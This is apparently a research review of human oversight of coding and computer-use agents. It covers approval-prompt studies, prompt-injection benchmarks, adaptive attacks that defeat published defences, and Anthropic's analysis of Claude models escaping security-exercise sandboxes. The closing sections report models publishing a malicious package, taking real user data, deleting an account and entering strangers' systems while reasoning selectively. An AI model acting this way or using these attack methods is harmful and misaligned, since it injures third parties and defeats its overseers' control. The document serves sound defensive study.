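Because the grader is a model, it may miss the same kinds of harm as the checker. It would then fail to count harm that the checker let through, making auto mode look better than it is. The grader also has to classify whether an action was unrequested when the user clicked "approve" on it. The comparison is consistent with the experiment, but it is too weak to persuade someone who doubted the experiment's results.

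### Single actions and whole plans

Claude Code's users approve 97% of single actions but reject 39% of plans. Neither figure measures how many dangerous proposals they catch. If one command in 100 were dangerous and users refused exactly those, they would still approve 99%, almost the same rate as users who approve everything. Telling the two groups apart requires planting a dangerous command and checking whether users refuse it.

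The rejected plans suggest that people who approve commands without much thought will still consider a plan if they are shown it once, in plain language, before the agent starts work.

*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence for planning. In the study, 48 people supervised agents on live websites under four strategies, which differed in how users delegated work and how closely they stayed involved. Agents took fewer problematic actions under the plan-based strategies, but users of those strategies were not correspondingly better at stopping a problematic action once it was visible. Whether people intervened depended both on the controls they had and on whether they could tell that a risky moment needed their judgment.

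Rejecting a plan also gives the agent more information than refusing a command does. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115. It recommends that tools let users specify whether they are refusing one action or ruling out a whole approach. An agent that receives only a refusal may look for another command with the same effect.

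But a plan covers only what the agent expects to do. PocketOS's founder could have approved a sensible plan and still lost the database, because the agent ran into the credential problem only after it started work.

### Rules that users write themselves

People might also protect themselves better by setting rules before the agent starts. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, a study run in August with 113 US adults who did not work in software. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as sorting an inbox and booking a ride to the airport. The day's goals required 11 of them. The other seven went beyond those goals and included buying a $25 lounge pass, reading private messages and permanently deleting an old timesheet.

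One group of 34 people approved or refused every action. For another 44, a model allowed the actions it classified as part of the task and passed the rest to the user. The remaining 35 first wrote a rule for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. Each rule either allowed the action, required the agent to ask first or forbade it.

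| | User approves everything | Model reviews first | User writes rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreaching actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on decisions and rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

People who wrote rules had the weakest protection. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than people who approved everything, with a plausible range of 8 to 32 points. The difference between the rule writers and the model-review group was less certain.

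Participants chose "ask first" for 114 of 140 rules, leaving the decision for later, and then approved 133 of the 199 overreaching actions they were asked about. Their "never" rules blocked all 31 overreaching actions they covered, but also blocked 11 actions that the task required. No required action needed private data, so a "never" rule for it would not have blocked any of them, but only 10 of the 35 participants chose one.

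People who had written rules approved 67% of the overreaching actions they saw, compared with 40% in the group that saw every action. Selection explains part of the gap, because the "never" rules had already removed some actions that people would have refused. But that could raise a 40% approval rate to at most about 50%. Perhaps people who had written a rule felt they had already dealt with the risk, though the data aren't enough to tell.

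The result was more worrying in the model-review group, where the model referred all seven overreaching actions to the user and users approved 46% of them. A checker that ends by asking the user can therefore lose much of its value. Cursor's checker sometimes asks the user, while auto mode usually refuses the action and leaves the agent to find another route.

Some of these approvals were probably not mistakes, since a traveler may want the $12 insurance and the user is entitled to extend the task. The clearest sign of a lapse comes from 56 cases in which a participant had said beforehand that the agent should never take that kind of action, but had left the rule at "ask first". Participants approved the action in 24 of these cases. Even they may have changed their minds, and no real money or messages were involved. Yan also recruited some of the rule-writing group later than the others,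 although the first 94 participants gave a similar result.

Participants felt about equally in control in all three groups, so asking users whether they feel in control is a poor way to choose between designs.

### What better prompts and closer checking achieve

An approval prompt that shows only the next action may leave out the reason to refuse it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who lets an agent send an auditor only the summary totals from some invoices. Later the agent asks to send the auditor a file called `report.csv`. The recipient is right and the file name looks harmless, but the agent built the file from the raw invoice rows.

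In the study, 80 volunteers each decided whether to approve 12 requests, half of them harmful, and saw one of four kinds of approval prompt. With a short description of the action, people approved 55.0% of the harmful requests. Exact details reduced this to 43.3%, and adding the user's original instruction and a full log reduced it to 32.5%. When the prompt used the same facts to state what the action would do, people approved 24.2%. Chance could explain this last improvement, but the overall drop is large. Approval of harmless requests also fell slightly, from 91.7% to 85.8%.

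Decisions on the better prompts, which stated the consequences, took a median of 33 seconds, compared with 16 seconds for the short descriptions. Over 50 prompts, that is about 28 minutes compared with 14. People who already click through short prompts are unlikely to spend twice as long on each.

| Study and prompt | People | Share of requests that were harmful | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
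| Anthropic, single command | 1,053 | One per session | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 20 | 6 of 12 | 45.0% |
| Yan, user approves everything | 34 | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, statement of consequences | 20 | 6 of 12 | 75.8% |

People who see a harmful request every two or three prompts soon learn to expect one. Such requests are rare in real use, so the higher rates in the table probably overstate how often people would catch them. But the participants and tasks also differed, so the table doesn't prove that rarity explains the difference in rates.

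Careful checking can fail too. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 programmers work with a coding agent that sometimes wrote faulty code which still passed the supplied checks. Participants did some extra checking in 65 of 71 such tasks but fixed the fault in only 28. Often they reran an example that could not have exposed it. In five tasks they produced evidence of the fault but didn't recognize it. When they failed, they usually rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

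Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the faults, and beginners fixed 17%. An obvious failure may have made people more alert for a while. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came right after an obvious one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. This evidence is weak because the second group had only six people.

Reviewers on real projects also come to approve more over time. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests from coding agents. Their approval rate rose from 27.9% in the earliest tenth of their reviews to 42.4% in the latest tenth, still far below 97%, and their comments per review fell by 22%. Their approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same period, so they weren't becoming more lenient in general. The agents may have improved, which would justify some of the change.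 *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) also suggests that the shift in behaviour may be small.

### Which kinds of human involvement have evidence behind them

Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and found that the developers set limits in advance, plan with the agent, watch it work and review the result. The evidence for these practices is uneven.

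Firm limits have the best support, provided they decide outright whether an action is allowed. A rule that always forbids an action doesn't depend on anyone paying attention later. Most people won't write such rules, so developers and administrators probably have to set them as defaults and let users loosen the ones that block useful work.

Reviewing an agent's plan has some support from Chen and colleagues and from the fact that users reject 39% of plans, but nobody has planted a dangerous step in a plan and counted how many people catch it. Reviewing finished work catches some faults, and skilled reviewers catch more, but it comes too late to prevent irreversible actions. Watching an agent work has the least evidence as a safeguard. People often fail to recognize when to step in, and a script can delete thousands of files before they react.

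Little evidence supports asking people to approve each action when prompts are frequent, though approval may still be useful for a few consequential actions that are clearly explained. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues from a model of reviewer fatigue that sending people too many actions can reduce safety. A rough calculation with Anthropic's rates illustrates this. If people review every action, they stop 5% of the dangerous ones. If a filter passes on only a few actions but misses 30% of the dangerous ones, and people catch 17% of the dangerous actions they see, they stop about 12% (0.7 × 17%), which is better but still far too low to rely on.

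Tools should not reduce the number of approval prompts by treating every past approval as a lasting preference. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue. Yan suggests a tool could instead propose a narrow rule, such as allowing messages to one recipient, and ask the user to confirm it.

### An experiment to separate poor prompts from poor attention

The testers who approved a dangerous command may not have read it, or they may have read it without understanding what it would do. Fewer prompts would help in the first case and clearer prompts in the second, but the existing studies don't show which case applies. Hossain and colleagues varied the prompt but kept harmful requests common, while Anthropic kept harmful requests rare but didn't test a clearer prompt.

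An experiment could vary both the wording of approval prompts and the number of earlier prompts. Researchers would randomly assign developers to see either the raw command or a statement of its effect next to their original request. They would place one dangerous command after either five or 60 ordinary ones. Developers would work on copies of their own projects and lose part of a bonus if they approved the dangerous command. Researchers would also count refusals of harmless commands, so that developers who refused everything wouldn't be credited with good judgment.

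Another group would see the dangerous command on its own, with unlimited time and a warning that it might be harmful. If nearly everyone in that group refused it, people can understand the command, and the failures during ordinary work come mainly from inattention. If many still approved it, the problem is the prompt or their lack of knowledge.

The researchers should also ask people how confident they are. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new display of an agent's steps that helped people find errors faster but, as Hossain and colleagues point out, also increased false confidence. *Are You Sure?* (2026), a study of 303 people's susceptibility to deceptive agents, recommends warnings that interrupt the user and make checking easy. The researchers could test such warnings as a further condition.

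Detecting an improvement from 5% to 10% after many prompts would take about 435 people per group, or roughly 1,700 across the four main groups, which is less than twice the number Anthropic recruited. If the clearer prompt helped after five ordinary prompts but not after 60, clearer wording would be worth adding mainly to products that rarely ask for approval.

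## What prompt-injection tests show about the defences

People who approve nearly every permission prompt are unlikely to catch an agent that is following a planted instruction, because the command it proposes may look routine. Defences against prompt injection therefore have to work mostly without the user. Researchers test these defences by attacking agents and counting how often the attacks succeed. Success rates range from 0% to more than 95%, and much of that spread comes from how hard the attackers tried, so a rate is hard to interpret without a description of the attacker.

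### How a test is built

Most current tests follow AgentDojo, which Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024. It gives the agent working tools for simulated banking, travel, messaging and office work. Damianakis and Psounis describe one of its scenarios, in which a user asks the agent to summarize an article Bob posted and send the summary to Alice. The attacker wants the agent to send Alice a phishing link. The attacker's text is on the same web page as the article, so the agent has to read that text to do the task.

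After the run, a program inspects the simulated accounts to check whether the agent completed the user's task and whether Alice received the link. Both checks are necessary because an agent that refused to open any web page would resist every attack but be useless, and an agent that sent both the summary and the link would look fine to the user even though the attack had succeeded.

Damianakis and Psounis used a version with 949 pairings of a user's task with an attacker's goal, 560 of them in the office suite. The program determines the result of each pairing by checking what changed in the simulated accounts, so the result is hard to dispute.

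Attack success rates can also be confusing because some researchers report them per attempt and others per scenario. If an attacker makes 100 attempts at each of 50 scenarios and succeeds once in each, the rate is 1% per attempt and 100% per scenario.

### Why fixed attacks came to flatter defences

AgentDojo came with attack texts written by hand. Most teams that built a defence tested it against those texts unchanged, a static attack. An adaptive attacker instead revises the text in response to the model or defence it faces.

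Fixed attack texts become less effective against newer models. Damianakis and Psounis report that AgentDojo's standard template hijacks Qwen3.6-35B, an open model, in 10.4% of scenarios and Claude Haiku 5.5 in 4.1%, with no defence added to either. An earlier study with a different set-up reported 30.7% for GPT-4o-mini. A defence tested with this template on a current model has few working attacks to stop, so it can appear highly effective even if it does very little.

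*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) also points out that a defence such as a filter can score well by learning superficial features of the standard attack texts. Rewording the attack may then be enough to get past it.

The standard texts are also narrow. Damianakis and Psounis sort injections into 34 techniques according to how the attacker constructs the text, and the template's successes against Qwen covered only five. They explain why this matters with a short formula. Let *R_c* be the share of scenarios in which an agent survives the best attacker who uses only techniques from class *c*. If *C* is the set of all classes and a test covers only some of them, *S*, then

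min *R_c* over *S* ≥ min *R_c* over *C*

An agent is only as safe as its defence against the class of attack it resists least well, so a test that leaves out some classes can make the agent look safer than it is but never less safe. The gap between apparent and actual safety can be large even when the attacker adapts. Google DeepMind found that Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios over 150 attempts, but only 36% when the attacker was restricted to one particular technique, so the general attacker had evidently not found the most effective attack.

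Wang and colleagues reviewed 78 papers, 37 of them on attacks. Of those 37, 14 used automated methods to search for more effective attack texts, but researchers testing defences still relied mainly on hand-written templates.

Researchers had already seen this pattern in image recognition, where defences that reported high robustness to fixed attacks repeatedly failed once somebody adapted the attack to them. Ma and colleagues cite a study that broke 13 defences whose designers had already tried adaptive attacks. That is a good reason to give more weight to tests by outsiders, who have less to gain from stopping early.

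### Twelve defences against a determined attacker

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, applied that lesson to language models. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences, ranging from simple prompting to specially trained models. Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

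Each attack ran in a loop that tried candidate texts, scored the results and used the scores to produce the next batch. A person, a second language model or an algorithm with access to the model's internals could run the loop. For each defence, the researchers chose the method they thought most likely to defeat it.

Two prompt-level defences did far worse against an adaptive attacker than against fixed attacks. Spotlighting marks untrusted text, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request. Nasr and colleagues ran AgentDojo's fixed attacks against both and saw success rates as low as 1%. When they used an adaptive search to find attacks, the rate rose above 95% for both. Much the same kinds of attack worked with or without the defences.

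They also ran an online competition in which more than 500 participants produced 265 working attacks against Spotlighting and 178 against Prompt Sandwiching. These counts don't show which defence is stronger, because they aren't success rates. In the scenarios where the researchers compared people with a fixed attack, people succeeded in every scenario and the fixed attack in none. Nasr and colleagues add that automated attacks on language models are still slow and expensive, and that skilled people routinely outperform them, so a defence that stops automated attacks may still fail against a person.

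However, some of the 12 defences in the study target jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get around the developer's rules, rather than prompt injection. The study also tested each defence alone, whereas most products stack several. It gave the attackers unlimited computing power, because the aim was to find out whether a defence could be broken, not how much work that would take. Nasr and colleagues would not call a defence secure if a cluster of processors could break it in a day. That is the usual standard in cryptography, but whoever sends Emily a fake invoice may not have that much computing power. The study is strong evidence that these defences guarantee nothing, but it doesn't establish much about how often they would fail in her inbox.

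### Four kinds of defence under newer tests

AutoDojo is closer to Emily's situation. Its attacker learns only whether each attempt succeeded, not which defence the agent has or what the user will ask. One planted text, such as a fake hotel review, therefore has to work for several different requests. A language model uses the record of earlier attempts to infer possible reasons they failed and write the next one, within a small budget. Ma and colleagues used AutoDojo to test ten defences with five models.

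On an agent running GPT-4o-mini, five of the ten defences kept the success rate of the fixed attacks close to zero. Only one of the five, Progent, which checks every tool call against a list of rules, also held against the adaptive attacker. The attack success rate against PIGuard, a filter built to detect injections, rose from 0% to 28.0%.

AutoPI tries a catalogue of techniques and then revises the attempts that failed. Damianakis and Psounis compared it with three other adaptive attackers. The table shows their results alongside those of the other two teams, with rates per scenario for Qwen and Haiku. Comparisons within a row are more reliable than comparisons between rows, because the models, tasks and number of attempts differ from row to row.

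| What the attacker faced | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added defence, Qwen3.6-35B | 10.4% | 84.1% | Damianakis and Psounis |
| Spotlighting or Prompt Sandwiching (prompt) | as low as 1% | above 95% | Nasr and colleagues |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 28.0% | Ma and colleagues |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (training) | 4.1% | 6.2% | Damianakis and Psounis |
| Progent (system design) | near zero | below 10% | Ma and colleagues |

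Prompt-level defences come out worst, which fits Ye and colleagues' finding that style counts for more than labels.

Filters do better, but their results don't carry over well between settings. Geng and colleagues compared eight defences, four of which only detect attacks, on tasks such as answering questions and summarizing documents. Their test, PIArena, gives the attacker goals that a criminal or spammer might have, including phishing links, hidden advertising and false notices that a subscription has expired. Older tests often used trivial goals, such as making the model name the longest river. Defences that did well on some PIArena tasks failed on others, and an adaptive attacker bypassed many of them.

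A filter can also lower the success rate of attacks while leaving most of the weaknesses in place. Damianakis and Psounis cite a test called ASPIRE, which counts how many distinct vulnerabilities an attacker can find. Of the three defences tested, PIGuard lowered the success rate most but removed only 12.5% of the vulnerabilities. None reduced the number of attack methods that worked.

The results for training are the hardest to summarize, because "training" covers both small research projects and the work that large companies put into their main models. At least 95% of the adaptive attacks by Nasr and colleagues succeeded against Meta-SecAlign, a research model trained to ignore injections. Claude Haiku 5.5 did far better. When Damianakis and Psounis gave AutoPI more than 500 attempts at each of 97 scenarios, it succeeded in six. The fixed template had already succeeded in four on the first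 try, so adapting the attack gained very little. None of the other three attackers did better than AutoPI.

This is probably the best independent evidence for the robustness view, but the sample is small. With six successes in 97, the true rate could plausibly be from 2% to 13%. AutoPI also used a mid-sized open model to write its attacks, and the results of Kurakin and colleagues suggest that a stronger model might find more that succeed. Damianakis and Psounis couldn't afford to test the strongest models, such as Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.

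Geng and colleagues still found high attack success rates against GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Those models are about a year old, which may fully explain the result. But developers may also have trained their models less against the kind of attack PIArena mostly tests, because most of its goals only change what the model writes. A false notice about a subscription looks much less like a crime than an order to forward contracts.

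To test defences built into a system's design, Damianakis and Psounis took 351 injections that had worked on unprotected Qwen and replayed each one with a defence in place. With Progent, 7.7% worked again, compared with 2.6% and 8.3% for two similar systems, DRIFT and ROPE. The researchers did not adapt the injections to the defences, so an attacker who did would succeed more often. The defences also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agents completed by 18 to 32 percentage points.

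These comparisons sensibly leave out CaMeL because its planning model never reads the planted text, so rewording an attack can't change the plan. We learn almost nothing about such a design from tests that rewrite attacks. It would be more useful to check whether its policies contain mistakes and how many ordinary tasks it can still do.

### Vague requests are easier to hijack

A benchmark average also hides large differences between tasks. Ma and colleagues divide user requests into three groups. In the first, the user states the action and all its details ("pay this account $40"). In the second, the user states the action but the agent has to find the details elsewhere ("pay the attached bill"). In the third, the user names no action and tells the agent to follow the instructions in the content it reads ("do what Alice's email asks").

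Attacks succeeded much more often with the last group, as one would expect, because the user has told the agent to follow instructions in a document and the attacker's text is now one of them. A rule that blocks everything outside the user's request doesn't help much when the request is this open-ended.

Ma and colleagues think that typical requests fall into the two vaguer groups, because people delegate to avoid spelling things out. If so, a benchmark of mostly precise requests understates the danger to ordinary users. Naming the exact object and action, which protects against an agent's wrong guesses, probably also helps against prompt injection.

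### Low rates for current products

Companies report much lower attack success rates for their latest products than most published defences achieved. A public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) gives these figures some outside support. In the competition, 464 people made more than 271,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, or in about 3% of attempts. The rate for individual models ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%.

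The participants could see the whole conversation, which a real attacker usually can't, so the rates may be too high. But an attempt counted only if the agent took the harmful action and met the scenario's conditions for concealing it, so the rates exclude hijacks that the user would have noticed. A model's results depended more on its family and how its developer had trained it than on how capable it was.

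Damianakis and Psounis report that Anthropic and Google now replay a fixed set of attacks from this competition in their safety reports. These attacks are better than AgentDojo's because people developed them against recent models, but they are still static. Anthropic warns in its system card for Opus 5.5 that fixed sets of known attacks "can provide a false sense of security", and it also runs adaptive tests.

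Anthropic says in its system card for Claude Opus 5 that the model's largest gains over Opus 4.8 in agent safety tests were in resistance to prompt injection. The Decoder reports that attackers given 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases, down from 5.5% with Opus 4.8. The September system card for Fable 5.1 gave a rate of 6.5% for Fable 5 with the same number of attempts. Opus 5 may be more resistant than Fable 5, or the two cards may have used different versions of the benchmark, since the competition's organizers planned to keep updating it.

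A model's resistance also depends on what it is doing. VentureBeat reported on the February 2026 system card for Opus 4.6, which gives separate results for each setting. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. When the model operated a computer through its screen and used extended thinking, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and 78.6% of attacks had succeeded at least once within 200 attempts. Added safeguards lowered that last figure only to 57.1%. A company could therefore report the coding result accurately and still leave out the model's weakness in computer use.

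### The Trajectory Labs test

The most favourable result for current products comes from a test that Anthropic commissioned from an outside company, Trajectory Labs. It covered the versions of Claude Code and Codex available on 17 July 2026. The testers prepared 72 scenarios, kept them secret from Anthropic and ran each one ten times. A successful attack would have done something irreversible outside the test, such as leaking data, committing fraud or stealing a password.

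| Agent | Without the automatic checker | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Fable 5, Opus 5, Sonnet 5) | 0.09% on average | 0% |
| Codex (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 19.03% | 5.83% |

With auto mode on, none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of the three Claude models. With Auto-review on, 42 of 720 succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol.

The test shows very little about auto mode, although Anthropic presents the result as a success for it. The Claude models resisted nearly every attack by themselves, which left the checker almost nothing to stop. If the 0.09% is an average over the same three models, it represents about two successful attacks in 2,160. The test is better evidence for OpenAI's checker, which cut the number of successful attacks by more than two thirds.

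The testers had optimized the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that was not among those compared. This was therefore a static test, in which nobody had adapted the attacks to the agents being tested. It isn't clear which models that favoured. Texts tuned to one Claude model might work best on other Claude models, which would make the zero more impressive. But Anthropic had plenty of opportunity to train its newer models against the kinds of attack that worked on Opus 4.7. In the public competition, attacks that had beaten the most resistant models often worked on the others too (44% to 81% of the time), while attacks that had beaten weak models rarely worked on strong ones. If Opus 4.7 is less resistant than Opus 5 and more resistant than GPT-5.6 Sol, the same pattern would produce very low attack success rates against Opus 5 and higher rates against GPT-5.6 Sol.

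The test used the same browser connection for both products and left out the safeguards in the companies' own browser extensions. Anthropic therefore says the results measure the underlying models more than complete products. The gap between the companies was wider when the agent operated a browser through screenshots than when tools returned text. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results, and Anthropic acknowledges that the new version could change them.

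The zero is still evidence that someone who copies a good attack that worked on an earlier model and aims it at a current Claude agent will probably fail. Finding out how auto mode or Auto-review does against a more determined attacker would take a test in which the attacker practises against that product.

### What a rate near zero means

The true success rate could be above zero even though none of the 720 attempts succeeded. If the attempts were independent, a rate as high as 0.4% would still produce that result about one time in twenty. But they were not independent, because the testers ran the same 72 scenarios ten times each. If a scenario tends to come out the same way on each run, the test is closer to 72 observations than 720, and the true share of vulnerable scenarios could be as high as 4%. The 42 successes against GPT-5.6 Sol could have come from as few as five scenarios or as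 many as 42, and a weakness confined to a few scenarios would be much easier to fix.

A small rate also grows with repetition. At 0.09% per attempt, the formula for repeated tries, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, gives:

| Independent attempts | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09% |
| 100 | 8.6% |
| 1,000 | 59% |

Damianakis and Psounis estimate that one AutoPI attempt against the open model takes about 0.6 seconds on a graphics processor, so 1,000 attempts would take around ten minutes. Attempts on a live product take more resources, and each failure gives the developer a chance to notice. But an attacker with an account on the same product can practise there without involving the victim.

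As with Fable 5, attacks succeed less often than the formula predicts, probably because some situations are much harder to attack than others. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time in a Gray Swan benchmark. The formula predicts that 38% would succeed within ten attempts and 99% within 100, but the observed rates were 33.6% and 63%. For Opus 4.6 operating a computer, a 17.8% success rate per attempt should make success nearly certain within 20 attempts, yet attacks still failed after 200 attempts in more than a fifth of the cases.

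This helps an individual user whose situation is hard to attack, but not a company with a million users. The company's expected number of successful attacks is the number of attempts multiplied by the average success rate, whether or not the attempts are independent.

In late 2025, Anthropic reported that 1.4% of prompt-injection attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 in a browser with improved safeguards, down from 8.0% for the model alone. The attacker adapted its texts and had 100 attempts in each environment. The share of environments it eventually broke into must have been at least 1.4% and was probably much higher. If the attempts had been independent, it would have been about 76%.

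A low attack success rate shows that attackers of a certain skill, with a certain number of attempts, mostly failed in the settings tested. That can justify using an agent for work where a rare failure would be tolerable. The rate doesn't show that a better attacker would fail, or that the same model is safe when it operates a computer through its screen, and it doesn't measure what an attacker gains by succeeding.

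### When training on more attacks backfires

Developers train the next model on attacks that work in tests, so they have an obvious reason to collect as many as possible. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, November 2026) describes an experiment that complicates this reasoning. Researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology ran two automated attackers against the same small model, Qwen3-4B, on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and produced 4,282.

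The researchers then trained one copy of the model on each collection and tested both copies with three attacks that neither had seen. The copy trained on the larger collection obeyed the attacker in up to 47.5% of tasks, compared with up to 27.5% for the copy trained on the smaller one.

These percentages represent 19 and 11 tasks out of 40, a difference that could be due to chance, though the same pattern in three of the four set-ups makes that less plausible. Simple attacks had already succeeded against the unprotected model on all 40 tasks, so the rates are much higher than they would be on a normal mix of tasks. The two collections also came from different attackers, so they differed in more than size. The experiment shows that a larger collection can be worse than a smaller one, but not that training on attacks makes a model easier to hijack than no training.

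The researchers' explanation is that an automated attacker that finds a working trick tends to reuse it with new wording, so the model learns to resist the same trick thousands of times. Damianakis and Psounis cite a more direct result from another team. After that team added attacks built on only two templates to a model's training, the success rate of an unfamiliar kind of attack rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

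According to Damianakis and Psounis, Anthropic's system card for Opus 5.5 describes how training to recognize injections in tool output made early versions of the model more likely to follow instructions hidden in text that the user had pasted. The employee whose cloud credentials Claude sent away had pasted this kind of text.

To address this, the Waterloo team's system, PIPETTE, rewards the attacker for finding new techniques as well as for succeeding. It also trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. After this training, ready-made attacks on AgentDojo succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average. Attackers who revised their texts over around 250 tries still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 difficult tasks. Unlike many defences, the training did not make the agent overcautious. Qwen3-4B completed 64.95% of ordinary tasks afterwards, compared with 61.86%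 before.

The number of attacks a vendor has trained on is therefore a poor measure of a product's safety. The number of different techniques would be more informative, although it depends on how someone draws up the list. AutoPI's broadest search found successful attacks on Qwen with 31 of the 34 techniques in its catalogue. Another attacker broke about twice as many scenarios, the most of any attacker, but used only 21 techniques.

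### Attacks outside the laboratory

Everything above comes from authorised attacks on agents. In August, Underhill (2026) reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals were developing tools to aim such attacks at AI agents. This suggests that they expect the attacks to be worth the effort, but it doesn't show how often the attacks succeed.

OpenAI says that training defeats most of the attacks it sees on ChatGPT, which also implies that real attempts are reaching a widely used product. At least one incident record describes a large loss, the export of customer data from a financial services firm. But many of the other public records are researchers' demonstrations, which are better evidence of what is possible than of what criminals are doing.

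Successful attacks are also easy to miss, because a user like Emily still gets her summary. A company might learn of a theft only when somebody uses the stolen material. A low count of known attacks is therefore weak evidence of safety. Many blocked attacks are also only weak evidence of danger.

Criminals may also use different techniques from those in the benchmarks. Damianakis and Psounis found earlier that the usual benchmarks for agents cover only two to four of the six classes of technique in their classification. People who faced a live defence relied much more on disguising text, imitating the format of trusted messages and applying social pressure than the attacks in the standard collections do. Developers could narrow this gap between benchmarks and real attacks by publishing how many attempts they detect per million sessions, how many they later confirm as successful, and which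 techniques the attackers used. Decoy files and passwords would help reveal successful attacks that otherwise go unnoticed, because no legitimate task would need to send them anywhere.

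## Whether an agent that oversteps is mistaken or misaligned

If nobody planted an instruction in Emily's inbox, her agent could have deleted her emails for three reasons. It may have misunderstood her and taken "suggest" as a polite way of saying "do". It may have understood that she wanted only a list, but deleted the emails anyway because a tidier inbox seemed to finish the job. Or it may have pursued a goal of its own that she did not want. These roughly match the honest mistake, the overeager action and the misaligned model in Anthropic's list of causes.

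Changing an agent's situation can help show why it overstepped. An agent that misunderstood should stop once someone corrects the mistake. One that is determined to finish the task may acknowledge the correction and continue, but should stop if it has permission to give up. An agent with a goal of its own would keep pursuing that goal even when the task didn't require it. It would also have a reason to hide what it did, but concealment alone doesn't prove that an agent has its own goal, because an agent may also hide a shortcut to make its work look finished.

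Emily can't run such a test. A developer can, by restarting the model from the middle of a recorded session with one detail altered.

### Claude's entry into real systems

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic did this for four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security exercises built by the same outside partner. In each exercise, the model had to retrieve a secret from a fictional target and was told it had no internet access. But a misconfiguration had left the internet connection open, and none of the prompts listed which systems were in scope. The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

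Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, all of them probably run by security companies that scan new packages. One leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter that company's live database.

Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target, downloaded the company's user data and deleted an account. An internal research model lost its target when the machine shut down on schedule, and then broke into a stranger's system nearby. An early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target and tried to abandon the exercise, but the command didn't work. It tried to give up seven more times and also entered a third party's system.

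Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed the first three incidents on 30 July. At the time, the company considered them closer to operational failures because Claude kept describing the internet as a simulation. McKerchar, of the security company Sophos, likewise drew lessons about containment in *When AI doesn't know the target is real*. By the end of August, according to TechSpot, Anthropic had also conceded that its models were not "perfectly aligned".

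In September it withdrew the July interpretation, which had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed. It now attributes the incidents to two forms of misalignment. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing. The other is recklessness, a tendency to keep trying to solve the task even when this could cause harm.

The main evidence of bias comes from showing Mythos 5 its own tool results again, one at a time and without the rest of the session. It judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system, but during the incident it had clearly said so about only 1%. Some of that gap is reasonable, because the model's instructions had said it was offline and the separate results lacked that context. But a model that was weighing the evidence should have become more doubtful that it was offline as the signs accumulated. When researchers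 paused the session at different points and asked, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible real-world effects up to about 88% of the time soon after it settled on its plan, and almost never by the time it published the package.

### What happened when the evidence changed

The edited reruns give a clearer picture of what would have stopped each model.

| What the researchers changed | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
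| Added signs that the internet was real | Mythos 5 | Said the target might be real in 88% of reruns, up from about 11%, but still left its sandbox in about 45% |
| Stated outright that the host was on the public internet | Mythos 5 | Never continued by the same route, though 22% of reruns looked for a simulated one |
| Added a record showing that the company was real | Opus 4.7 | Acted against the target in 67% of reruns, compared with 69% before |
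| Added a notice on the company's system forbidding access | Opus 4.7 | Acted in 23%, almost always only to read |
| Added a note to the user's message forbidding access | Opus 4.7 | Stopped every time |
| Allowed the model to end an impossible task without penalty | Internal research model | Gave up every time, within four turns of losing its target |

Opus 4.7's behavior comes closest to a misunderstanding. It identified the company as real but assumed the company was part of the exercise, and it mostly held back when something contradicted that assumption. It was also careless, since it questioned its permission in only 1.5% of reruns.

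Mythos 5 looks much more like an agent pressing on, because stronger evidence changed what it said but not what it did. It wasn't wholly indifferent to real harm, though, since an unmistakable statement stopped it from using the original route.

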